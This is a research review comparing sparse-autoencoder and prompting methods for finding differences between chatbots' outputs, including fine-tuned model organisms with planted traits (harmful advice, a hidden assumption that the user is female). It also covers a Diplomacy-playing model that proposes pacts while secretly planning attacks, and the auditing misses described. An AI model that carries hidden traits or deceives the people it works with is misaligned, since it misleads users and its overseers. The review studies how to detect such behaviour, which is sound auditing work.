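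The biggest difference was a drop in average reply length from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, which had nothing to do with harm. The SAE method can't directly measure length and didn't report the drop. The prompting method's hypothesis about it applied to 83% of the new prompts, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model 94% of the time. The true gap may be larger, since the researchers capped replies at 1,024 tokens, which would have cut off the longest ones.

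Missing a difference in length is embarrassing, but a few lines of code can compare average lengths before either method runs. An analyst who uses an SAE should probably do this anyway, because length can greatly distort the frequency differences.

### A chatbot trained to assume a female user

The second model organism was a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, without saying so outright. Neither method found this. Both instead reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, which made the model's replies less detailed and sometimes repetitive or broken.

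This time the SAE method detected the shorter replies. One of its hypotheses was that the fine-tuned model gives shorter, more direct answers that end soon after the main point. This hypothesis seems to have come from latents that activate near the end of a message, so an SAE can sometimes detect length indirectly. The judge found that the hypothesis applied to 33% of the new prompts, compared with 83% for the prompting method's plainer statement that the replies were shorter.

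Kempf and colleagues then investigated why both methods had missed the assumption about gender. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model made the assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. So either the methods overlooked the assumption in the replies to the WildChat prompts, or those replies hardly contained it.

To find out, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. Only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. For each of these, the team collected 200 replies from each model and had a judge decide whether each reply assumed a female user. Both models made this assumption in less than 7% of replies. The original model did so slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

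For a larger test, the team rated 19,855 WildChat prompts and kept the 513 with the highest possible score. They again found no significant difference. The fine-tuned model's habit was real, but it rarely appeared in answers to the sort of questions WildChat users ask.

If 7% of replies to the 57 suitable prompts assumed a female user, that would be only about four replies in the corpus of 1,000, with a similar number from the original model. Even if the fine-tuned model had assumed a female user on half of the suitable prompts and the original model never had, the difference could have gone unnoticed, because it would have been 2.9 percentage points, just under the threshold that Jiang and colleagues use to select latents.

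The measurements are also less precise than they look, because the judges were inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues used two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, which disagreed about which model made the assumption more often on English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave different labels to two similar replies about what to pack for Morocco. Both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but one was labelled as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. When the true rate is only a few per cent, errors like this could account for much of the measured rate.

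The Gemma test is therefore a poor measure of either method's ability to find a difference. The answer key described what the researchers had trained the model to do, but both methods had access only to what the model had written. The test does show that the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts aimed at a particular behaviour might bring it out clearly enough to detect, but a developer would first have to suspect that the behaviour exists.

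## Which method's descriptions hold up when the differences are unknown?

When the true differences are unknown, researchers can still check whether a method's hypotheses are true of the texts. Jiang and colleagues did this for six comparisons of chatbot replies and concluded that an SAE finds larger differences than prompting does. Kempf and colleagues later compared an SAE with a stronger prompting method on new prompts and found the two about equal.

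### Six comparisons of chatbot replies

Jiang and colleagues collected ten models' replies to 1,000 chat prompts. They compared each of three target models, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other nine. The ten models also included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The verified difference is the target model's share minus the highest share among the other nine.

Each of the remaining comparisons used two corpora. One compared LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna. The others tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently when a system prompt said it was being evaluated, or that it was being deployed in production. Gemini answered 2,000 programming problems with each of these system prompts and again with no system prompt.

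The team compared the SAE method with LLM-S, which summarises remarks about individual prompts, and LLM-C, which clusters them. Each method could produce up to ten hypotheses per comparison, and an LLM judge checked every hypothesis against every reply. The team reported the average verified difference per hypothesis and the verification rate, the share of hypotheses with a verified difference above one percentage point. They also measured coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one hypothesis is true of the target's reply and of no other reply.

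The SAE method had the highest average verified difference. In comparisons of one model with nine others, it also had the highest verification rate and coverage. With two corpora, the verification rates were similar, and the SAE's coverage was similar or slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that prompting remains useful for comparing two models, or when cost matters little.

They attribute the SAE's lead to how each method combines evidence from many documents. An SAE's dictionary limits what it can express, but each latent is the same item in every document, so code can count it. A prompting method starts from free-text remarks, such as "uses a table" and "lays out the options side by side", and has to identify which of them describe the same thing.

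The wording of the baselines' prompt may explain why nine rivals made the task harder. Gemini has to list properties that the target's reply has and none of the other replies have. Suppose all ten models tell an anecdote in 10% of their replies, independently. Only the target will tell one on about 39 of 1,000 prompts (0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039), so Gemini may record up to 39 remarks about the target's anecdotes, although the target isn't unusual. Gemini can also list properties that the target lacks and all the other replies share. With one rival, it can therefore record the prompts on which only the rival tells an anecdote. Nine rivals almost never all tell one on the same prompt, so the remarks contain little evidence against the false hypothesis that the target tells more anecdotes than the others.

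### The hypotheses behind the averages

Jiang and colleagues publish every hypothesis that passed the one-point threshold. The table compares the SAE's hypotheses with those from LLM-C, which was usually the stronger baseline. Differences are in percentage points, and the means exclude hypotheses that failed the threshold.

| Target | Largest difference, SAE | Largest difference, LLM-C | Mean, SAE | Mean, LLM-C | Valid hypotheses, SAE | Valid hypotheses, LLM-C |
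|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 32.9 | 14.7 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 34.6 | 22.4 | 16.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 | 13.1 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| "Deployed" prompt | 18.2 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 5 | 10 |
| "Evaluated" prompt | 23.4 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6 | 9 |

In four of the six comparisons, both methods identify much the same habit as the largest difference. For Grok-4, the habit is ending replies by inviting further interaction, and both methods rank GPT-5 second. For GPT-OSS-120B, it is using tables.

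The paper's best-known finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the nine other models. In one example, a riddle starts with eggs in a carton but asks how many have left the basket, and Grok-4 points out that the riddle never mentioned a basket. The SAE method found a difference of about 20 points. LLM-S and LLM-C also produced hypotheses about anticipating ambiguities, with differences of 17.7 and 17.8 points.

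The methods' means differ more than their largest findings because each weaker hypothesis a method adds lowers its mean. For the "deployed" prompt, the SAE's five valid hypotheses average 16.0 points and LLM-C's ten average 10.0. But LLM-C's best five average 15.6, so nearly the whole gap comes from its other five, which are also valid.

The verification rate has a similar weakness. LLM-C always turns ten clusters into ten hypotheses, of which 50% were verified for Grok-4 and 100% for the "deployed" prompt. When Gemini merged latents for the SAE method, it was told it didn't need to fill its quota, so it could leave out doubtful hypotheses, which LLM-C couldn't do. This mattered a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where nine of LLM-C's ten hypotheses failed.

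Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the best case for the SAE in other respects. The SAE's top hypothesis was that Gemini's replies open with a confident or enthusiastic affirmation, such as "Of course!" LLM-C also detected the openings, but described them as conversational, engaging and often reassuring or appreciative. Many other models' openings probably fit that description, so the difference was only 13.1 points, compared with 50.9 for the SAE's hypothesis. This supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation, because LLM-C seems to have found the habit but left out what made it distinctive when naming the cluster.

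Some of the SAE's advantage comes from overlap between its hypotheses. Its two strongest hypotheses for Grok-4 are that it offers continued help (46.3 points) and that it asks for more context (45.6). These probably describe many of the same closing lines, and LLM-C covers both in one sentence. Counting the two as one lowers the SAE's mean from 32.9 to 28.7, which is still about twice LLM-C's.

Coverage counts each prompt only once, but it can be high without any real difference between the models. Suppose ten unrelated properties each appear in 20% of both models' replies. The target's reply has a given property and the other model's reply lacks it on 16% of prompts (0.2 × 0.8). This happens for at least one of the ten properties on 83% of prompts (1 − 0.84¹⁰). When the target is compared with nine rivals, and all nine replies must lack the property, the figure is only about 24%. Coverage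 is therefore more informative in the comparisons with nine rivals, where the SAE led, than in the two-corpus comparisons, where a method can score higher by offering more hypotheses.

The six comparisons also overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent ones would. The three that compare one model with nine others all use the same ten sets of replies, and both system prompts mainly made Gemini explain more before giving its code.

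### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues object that the verified difference mixes how often a property appears with how reliably it identifies the right model. Their judge compares the two replies to each prompt. Its verdict J is 1 if it picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if the hypothesis doesn't apply. For n prompts, they define frequency and accuracy as

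f = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

acc = (number with J = 1) / (number with J ≠ 0)

The judge picks the right model on a share f·acc of all prompts, and the wrong model on a share f(1 − acc). The verified difference for this judge, which they write as vfd, is the gap between these shares:

vfd = f·acc − f(1 − acc) = f(2·acc − 1)

In their example, a rare hypothesis and a universal one both score 0.1. The rare one applies to 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model, which gives 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1). The universal one applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time, which gives 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1). Out of 1,000 prompts, the rare one is right on 100 and never wrong, while the universal one is right on 550 and wrong on 450.

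These hypotheses are equally good for guessing which of two replies came from which model. If an analyst tosses a coin whenever the hypothesis doesn't apply, the guess is right with probability f·acc + (1 − f)/2, which equals 1/2 + vfd/2, or 55% in both cases. This is the classification accuracy that Zhong and colleagues used to define the task, with ties counted as half. But a developer would want to treat the two hypotheses differently, because the rare one picks out 100 replies with a distinctive habit, while the universal one describes a slight tendency that might not be visible in any single reply.

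Two hypotheses with the same score can also differ in how strong their evidence is. The standard error of the verified difference is √((f − vfd²)/n). With 500 prompts, this is 0.013 for the rare hypothesis and 0.045 for the universal one, so a score of 0.1 is about 7.5 standard errors from zero for the rare hypothesis and 2.2 for the universal one.

Real hypotheses show the same contrast. Kempf and colleagues compared a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. One hypothesis from their prompting method, that the preview structures its replies with clear headings and sections, applied to 87.4% of prompts with an accuracy of 70.0%, which gives a verified difference of 35.0 points. The hypothesis that the preview uses tables applied to 11.4% with an accuracy of 96.5%, which gives 10.6 points. Ranking by verified difference puts structure far ahead, although tables are much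 better evidence that a reply came from the preview.

One drawback of reporting frequency and accuracy separately is that both depend on how readily the judge declares a tie. Kempf and colleagues tell their judge to apply four tie-breaking rules before answering that neither reply fits better. Suppose a hypothesis applies to 10% of prompts and is always right there, and the judge picks a reply at random on another 20%. The measured frequency rises to 30% and the accuracy falls to 67%, but the verified difference stays at 0.1 because the random picks cancel out.

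### The test on new prompts

Kempf and colleagues measured frequency and accuracy on their 500 new prompts for the two fine-tuned chatbots and the two Gemini versions. The Gemini versions were the only models whose differences nobody knew in advance.

On the fine-tuned chatbots, both methods had a mean accuracy above 87%. On Gemini, the SAE averaged 72.3% and prompting averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the changes between Gemini versions were subtler than those from fine-tuning, or depended more on context. Frequencies ranged from near zero to near 100% for both methods, and neither was consistently higher.

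The paper concludes that the methods are comparable overall, but the nine-point gap on Gemini deserves some weight because that comparison is closest to real use, even though it covers only one pair of models. The SAE's hypotheses may also have been easier to judge, since it is easier to tell whether a reply contains the vertical bars and hyphens of a table than whether it is "narrative-driven". Several hypotheses describe formatting, so they are not independent tests of the method that produced them.

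Before the test on new prompts, the judge checked every hypothesis on the original replies, and Kempf and colleagues dropped those for which it favoured the wrong model. The acceptance rate, which is the share of hypotheses kept, was usually higher for prompting. The gap was large on Gemma, where the SAE method had 15 hypotheses left, or about 38% if it had produced all 40 that the team requested. The accuracy figures therefore cover only the hypotheses that passed this check. An analyst who skipped it would see more false hypotheses, especially from the SAE method.

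However, comparing the methods by acceptance rate is unfair to the SAE method. The prompting method's 65% rule had already removed clusters without a clear direction, based on remarks about the same replies that the judge then read. The SAE method had no such filter and had to produce four times as many hypotheses as in its original design, so it probably relied on weaker evidence.

Kempf and colleagues also checked two of the Gemini findings without a judge, using search patterns called regular expressions. By this count, tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies, a difference of 13.2 points. The verified difference based on the judge's verdicts was 10.6 points for the prompting method's hypothesis about tables and 8.4 for the SAE's. The judge's verdicts therefore gave roughly the right difference in both cases, though somewhat low.

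The share of replies with equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE method identified the increase in mathematical notation directly, while the prompting method only implied it by describing the stable version as lacking advanced formatting. These checks solidly support both methods' claims about formatting, but no search pattern could confirm that the stable version has a more conversational tone.

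### Why the two verdicts differ

The two papers' results conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Kempf and colleagues compared only two corpora at a time, and with two corpora Jiang and colleagues also found similar verification rates and similar or slightly worse coverage for the SAE. The SAE's clear lead came when Jiang and colleagues compared one corpus with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues didn't test. The teams also overlap, since the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda is an author of both papers.

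The stronger prompting method probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. It records which model each remark describes, which would show that the hypothesis about anecdotes is false, because the remarks would describe each model about equally often. The number of clusters can also vary, so the method doesn't have to list ten items regardless of what the data contain.

A comparative judge also helps prompting methods, because it can detect differences of degree. The judge that Jiang and colleagues use reads one reply at a time, so it can miss these differences, just as latent counts do. For example, a judge can hardly tell from one reply whether a model gives "significantly shorter" replies. Prompting methods produce many hypotheses about differences of degree because they begin by comparing two replies.

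Other changes are harder to assess. Giving the reader model the prompt along with the reply should help the SAE, while asking for 40 hypotheses instead of ten probably lowers the average quality of its hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues made all these changes together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one mattered. Running the original LLM-C on the Gemini replies would separate the effect of the better clustering from that of the new judge. It would be equally useful to test the improved pipeline on comparisons of one model with nine others.

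The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the conclusion that prompting matches the SAE on many dimensions. The evidence supports this when comparing two models' answers to the same prompts, but it is still unclear whether it holds when comparing many models.

### Unpaired corpora

Neither paper tested unpaired corpora in these comparisons, although most collections of text have no natural pairs. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal, and looked for changes in its behaviour during training. The games were unpaired, since early ones don't match late ones one to one.

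For the SAE method, the team measured how strongly each latent's activity correlated with the training step. A language model described the latents, discarded uninteresting ones and grouped those with similar meanings. For the prompting method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game record, reducing it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then summarised the summaries from each stage of training. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and wrote the hypotheses.

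Yan and colleagues showed three LLM judges two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The judges answered once without a hypothesis and once with one. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their answers. Of the 29 hypotheses from grouped latents, 26 passed, compared with 9 of 20 from single latents and 3 of 14 from prompting. Those that passed included descriptions of the model adopting the persona of Napoleon and of it switching languages mid-conversation.

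The test suited the SAE, so its win may be less decisive than it looks. One excerpt in each pair came from text that matched the hypothesis, and an SAE can locate such text exactly. Several of the hypotheses from prompting concerned long-term strategy, such as proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players, which is seldom visible in a 250-token excerpt. The hypothesis about pacts improved the judges' accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, but its p-value was 0.65, so there may have been too few usable excerpts for a fair test.

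People's reactions were also less favourable to the SAE than the judges' scores were. Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy rated the prompting method's hypotheses highly and called some very helpful. Yan and colleagues separately tested whether hypotheses help people with a practical task. They found that most of the prompting hypotheses didn't help, that only some of the SAE's were useful, and that even interesting SAE findings could make people do worse.

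Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on unpaired text, using congressional bill summaries, though the differences were known. Their two corpora differed within six topics. On health, for example, one might discuss mental health and the other the drug industry. Each method produced three hypotheses. Xu and colleagues scored only how well these matched the differences in three social policy topics, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same.

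When all six topics were equally common, direct prompting scored 0.32, and an SAE with a regression to select latents scored 0.56. When the social policy topics were rare in one corpus, prompting fell to 0.07 and the SAE to 0.39. The language model may well have described more obvious differences in the other topics, which were real but did not count toward its score. The SAE's score was barely above the random baseline of 0.35, and rose to 0.73 only after Xu and colleagues adjusted the regression for topic.

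Together with the Diplomacy results, this suggests that prompting is less competitive when documents have no counterparts. But neither study used Jiang and colleagues' SAE pipeline or combined prompting with clustering.

### False and missed differences

The share of hypotheses that pass testing also depends on how much the corpora differ. Pope and colleagues used a prompting method to compare a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning. On average, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed a significance test on new prompts. With the same prompts and procedure, only 41 of 135 passed for a model with edited knowledge. A difference in pass rates between studies may therefore be weak evidence that one method is better than another.

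Without such tests, prompting can produce mostly false findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95 for several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. These methods described one model's behaviour at a time, such as how often it draws orange cats, so the rates may not apply to descriptions of differences between corpora.

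Their basic remedy spends half of the available queries on proposing hypotheses and half on testing them with new outputs. Each test gives a p-value, which the procedure converts into an e-value, a measure of evidence that grows as the p-value shrinks:

E = κp^(κ−1)

where the analyst fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. To hold the false discovery rate at α when testing at most K hypotheses, the procedure sorts them by e-value. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα), and reports the top k.

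With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of 100, but if five findings are strong, each needs only 20. For κ = 0.5, these e-values correspond to p-values of 0.000025 and 0.000625. Madras and colleagues used a somewhat less strict version, which lowered the false discovery rate to about 0.1 but yielded 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

The guarantee holds even when the hypotheses overlap, as they often do when several concern tables or headings. The procedure doesn't depend on where a hypothesis came from, so an analyst could apply it to hypotheses from an SAE, although Madras and colleagues didn't test one.

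Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues measured how many differences their methods missed in these comparisons, a limit that Kempf and colleagues acknowledge. The published lists for GPT-OSS-120B show that the methods can miss large differences. LLM-S and LLM-C both found that the model adds short summaries under headings such as "TL;DR", with differences of 16.6 and 16.8 points. This would have ranked third among the SAE's valid hypotheses, but none of them covers it. Neither baseline's list includes the corrupted characters that the SAE found.

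The overlap between two methods can be used to estimate roughly how many differences both have missed. Suppose an SAE finds 20 true differences, prompting finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. Prompting has found half of the SAE's differences. If the methods work independently, it has probably found about half of all the differences, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The number missed is probably higher, because both methods tend to find conspicuous differences and miss the same faint ones.

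## Which method finds subtler differences?

A difference between two corpora can be subtle because it is fine-grained (a symbol or a turn of phrase), rare (found in only a few documents) or implicit (a pattern that shows only over a whole text, such as repeated avoidance of the question). SAEs tend to produce more fine-grained descriptions, while prompting tends to produce descriptions of whole replies. Both methods can miss rare differences, for different reasons.

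### Symbols or behaviour

Kempf and colleagues rated how abstract each hypothesis was on a scale of 1 to 5. Hypotheses about specific words or punctuation scored 1 or 2, those about sentence or paragraph structure scored 3, and those about a whole reply's strategy or attitude scored 4 or 5. Across the three pairs of chatbots, the prompting method's mean score was between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE's was between 2.4 and 3.5. The gap was widest for the Gemma models, where prompting averaged 4.17 and the SAE 2.71. The SAE's scores also varied more, because some of its hypotheses were about single tokens and others about behaviour.

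Other studies found the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues noticed that their SAE produced specific hypotheses, such as asking a clarifying question, while prompting produced broad ones, such as flawed reasoning. In the Diplomacy games that Yan and colleagues studied, SAE latents picked up royal titles and ultimatums, which the summaries largely missed, while the summaries picked up coordinated alliances against Germany. *BehaviorBox* (2025) used an SAE for a slightly different task, finding kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It found differences in formatting, specialist vocabulary and syntax that don't show up in a model's average score.

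Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Jiang and colleagues ask for the most specific property that separates a latent's positive and negative examples, whereas Kempf and colleagues ask for the theme that a cluster of remarks shares. A different prompt could probably make the descriptions of SAE latents somewhat more abstract.

But another experiment by Kempf and colleagues suggests that starting from tokens also matters. They looked for places in a reply where the two Gemini versions disagreed most about the next token, and scored each place as

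score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the models' predictions differ. H₁ and H₂, the entropies of the predictions, measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by their sum favours places where both models are confident but disagree. The team then had each model continue the text 20 times from the highest-scoring places. The differences were again mostly about formatting. At one place, the preview version always opened a formula with two dollar signs, while the stable version always used one. This method used no SAE, so any method that compares texts token by token may tend to find low-level differences.

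### What are the ratings worth?

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 gave the ratings, and Kempf and colleagues averaged them. Each model was given one hypothesis at a time, with example hypotheses for scores of 1, 3 and 5, and was told to assume the hypothesis was true. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's biases, but not of any biases that all three share. Kempf and colleagues consider the absolute scores hard to interpret and rely on the comparison between methods.

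That comparison seems sound for abstraction. The rating prompt has the models base their scores on which unit of text must be examined to check the hypothesis, which is a fairly concrete criterion, and the gap between methods is large. However, an abstract hypothesis isn't necessarily subtle. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives much shorter replies scored 4.0, even though the difference is obvious at a glance.

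The same three models also rated how interesting each hypothesis would be to a researcher if it were true. The means were close, between 1.8 and 2.7 for both methods. The SAE led on Qwen by 2.71 to 2.24, but the individual scores cast doubt on that lead. The models gave 2.67 to "Provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" and 4.33 to the SAE's hypothesis that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful or unethical actions. Both describe the same misbehaviour, and the detail about connecting words hardly makes it more important. The raters may have scored the second hypothesis higher because it sounds more specific or surprising.

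People's ratings can mislead too. On average, the Diplomacy experts Yan and colleagues consulted wanted to explore 90% of the prompting hypotheses further, compared with 85% of those from groups of latents and 63% from single latents. But when 32 volunteers used hypotheses to tell early from late training excerpts, only one prompting hypothesis, about a growing focus on opposing Germany, improved their accuracy, by 41 percentage points. An SAE hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence improved it by 52 points, while another about switching languages reduced it by 28.

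The language-switching hypothesis failed partly because the behaviour was rare. Several pairs of excerpts contained no example of it, so the hypothesis was useless for those pairs even if it was true.

### When is the low-level description more useful?

Both methods found that the preview version of Gemini uses more tables. The prompting method's hypothesis was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which three raters gave an average abstraction score of 3.0. The SAE's hypothesis was that it uses more table syntax, specifically the pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters that separate columns and headers. Its average abstraction score was 1.33. All three raters gave both hypotheses the lowest score for interestingness.

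The prompting version is easier to understand, explains what the symbols are for, and also covers tables written in another format. The SAE version is more useful for acting on the finding because it names the characters to look for. A programmer can turn it into a search pattern and count tables in millions of replies without an LLM judge. The same pattern can find replies that would show users rows of stray pipes and hyphens in an app that doesn't support this table format.

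Yan and colleagues compared a successful training run with one that stopped improving. The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch of training, but a classifier using 20 latents could tell their games apart fairly well from the sixth. Most of the signal came from one latent, which responded to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. The model in the successful run had learned to use the command, and the other hadn't. A broader description, such as "plays more effectively", would have been true of the successful model but wouldn't have helped the developers find what to fix.

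Low-level descriptions can also hide an important finding. A developer skimming a list of hypotheses might assume the one about connecting words is only about grammar and stop reading before the part about harm. Kempf and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using an SAE to detect a pattern and a language model to describe what it means. The merging step already does some of this, but it uses one example per latent, which may not be enough to reveal the behaviour behind a symbol.

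### Patterns across a whole text

Abstraction ratings measure how abstractly hypotheses are worded, so they can't show whether an SAE can detect implicit properties. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence from a search task. They described a property in words and ranked 10,000 chatbot replies by how strongly the latents with relevant labels fired. They compared this with a search using dense embeddings, in which a language model first expanded the query. The table shows some of the properties on which the two methods differed most. The scores measure how near the top each method ranked the relevant replies, and 1 is perfect.

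| Property of the reply | Embeddings | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a repetitive loop | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Switches between languages | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Speaks as a particular character | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Is brief | 0.66 | 0.43 |

For a query about repetitive loops, the embeddings returned a text that discussed loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated a French phrase over and over. A latent can detect such a loop because, by the third repetition, the activations on a single token contain enough information about the earlier text to show that the phrase is repeating.

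Brevity is different, because nothing in the first 50 words of a reply shows that it will end soon. The most relevant latent the search found was for instructions requesting brief replies, so it responded to mentions of brevity rather than to short replies. This suggests that an SAE can detect an implicit pattern that becomes apparent at some point in the text, but does worse when the evidence is a property of the whole document, such as its length. The comparison was with embeddings, so it doesn't show how an SAE would compare with a language model that reads each reply.

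SAEs are harder to use on long documents. The software that Jiang and colleagues used to run their SAE accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so they analysed only shorter texts. Yan and colleagues cut their much longer games into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. A latent can detect a threat within one piece, but it can't link a betrayal to preparations the player made 20,000 tokens earlier. Summaries can preserve such connections, which is probably why prompting was better at finding long-term strategy.

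### Rare combinations within one corpus

The best evidence on rare properties comes from tests in which Jiang and colleagues hid unusual texts in a corpus. These tests concern properties that occur together within one corpus, not differences between two corpora, so they are only indirect evidence about corpus comparison.

Besides the Croatian texts with emojis and the baseball texts in slang, the team hid conservative economic opinions written in an academic tone. To find these combinations with the SAE, they looked for pairs of latents that fire in the same documents more often than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

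NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of documents on which latent i fires, and P(i, j) is the share on which both fire. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire in the same documents. Suppose ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, all ten contain emojis, and five other texts do too. The score is then log(0.01 / (0.01 × 0.015)) / (−log 0.01), or about 0.91, even though the combination occurs in only 1% of the texts. The team removed obvious pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", by keeping only pairs of latents whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

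This recovered the hidden combinations in the corpus of 1,000 texts, where the language model's success depended on the order of the texts. The team split the larger corpus of 10,000 texts into ten batches for the language model, which could name up to ten combinations per batch. The table shows in how many batches it found each hidden combination. The last two rows concern the same hidden texts.

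| Hidden combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Across the four rows, the model succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts at the lowest rate, 10 at the middle rate and 19 at the highest. At 0.2%, each batch of 1,000 contains about two hidden texts on average. If chance decides where they fall, about 40% of batches contain fewer than two, so those batches have no repeated pattern to find. The SAE method doesn't have this problem because code counts features across all 10,000 texts at once.

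The comparison still favours the SAE somewhat. The language model had to name the combination among its ten guesses, whereas the SAE method only had to include it in a longer list of pairs. Jiang and colleagues identified the right pairs by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji". An analyst who didn't know what was hidden would have to read through the list, which contained a smaller share of relevant pairs when the hidden texts were rarer.

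The same search also found a correlation that nobody had planted. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open chatbot, latents for mathematics, lists and equations in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the replies, because many answers to maths problems included "I hope it is correct". A language model proposed 100 correlations in the same data but missed this one. Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and sometimes used it even when answering programming questions, while a Llama model of the same size never did.

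### Why ranking by frequency difference hides rare properties

NPMI can find rare combinations because it compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance. The usual SAE method for comparing corpora doesn't adjust for chance, and its threshold of three percentage points would discard a combination found in 1% of chatbot A's replies and none of chatbot B's.

Dividing by the standard error helps, but it also favours common latents when the corpora are very large, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. Ratios favour rare latents instead. *Measuring Keyness* (Evert, 2022) proposes a compromise, the conservative log ratio (LRC), which uses the smallest ratio that is still plausible given the data. Evert developed it for words but recommends counting documents where possible, so it is easy to apply to latents.

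Suppose a latent fires on f₁ of the n₁ documents in A and f₂ of the n₂ in B. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for A's share of all f₁ + f₂ firings, widened to allow for the number of latents tested. If the interval includes the share expected with no difference, LRC is 0. Otherwise, the analyst takes the end of the interval closest to that share, π, and calculates

LRC = log₂[n₂π / (n₁(1 − π))]

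The table applies this to invented counts from 1,000 replies by each chatbot, allowing for 60,000 latents.

| Latent | A | B | Difference in points | Ratio | LRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 400 | 340 | +6.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unrequested legal warning | 30 | 1 | +2.9 | 30 | 0.35 |
| Name of a minor novelist | 3 | 0 | +0.3 | infinite | 0 |

Ranking by difference puts numbered lists first and drops the legal warnings, although chance could easily explain the lists after so many tests. Ranking by ratio puts the novelist first based on three replies. Only the legal warnings have a positive LRC. Their value of 0.35 means they are at least about 1.3 times as common in A, a cautious estimate given that the observed ratio is 30. Lowering the three-point threshold without changing the ranking wouldn't help much, because at most 200 latents are relabelled and common ones would still fill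 most of those places.

No ranking can find a property that never appears in the corpus. If a chatbot misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A researcher who can query both chatbots doesn't have to wait for a rare behaviour to appear. In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind built agents that compare two models by writing prompts, reading the replies and deciding what to ask next. Each agent starts from an ordinary request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and has at most ten turns. It can request up to five replies to each prompt from each model. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that contradict its hypothesis, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak. If it does report a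 difference, it must state what the models do differently and when.

The team ran 50 agents on each pair of models, each with a different starting prompt. One agent found that when asked for a story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used a variety of names and both genders. Another found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. A random sample of chat prompts would probably include too few such requests to reveal either pattern. These examples are favourable because Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, but they held up when the team spot-checked them.

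With small samples, an agent could easily mistake chance for a real difference. The probability that a pattern appears by chance in all five of one model's replies and none of the other's is under 1%. But that figure applies only if the agent chose the pattern beforehand, and an agent that reads the replies first can choose from hundreds of patterns. The team therefore ran the agents on pairs of identical models, where any reported difference is false. The agents seldom reported one. The team expects to reduce the error rate further by having a separate agent test each hypothesis.

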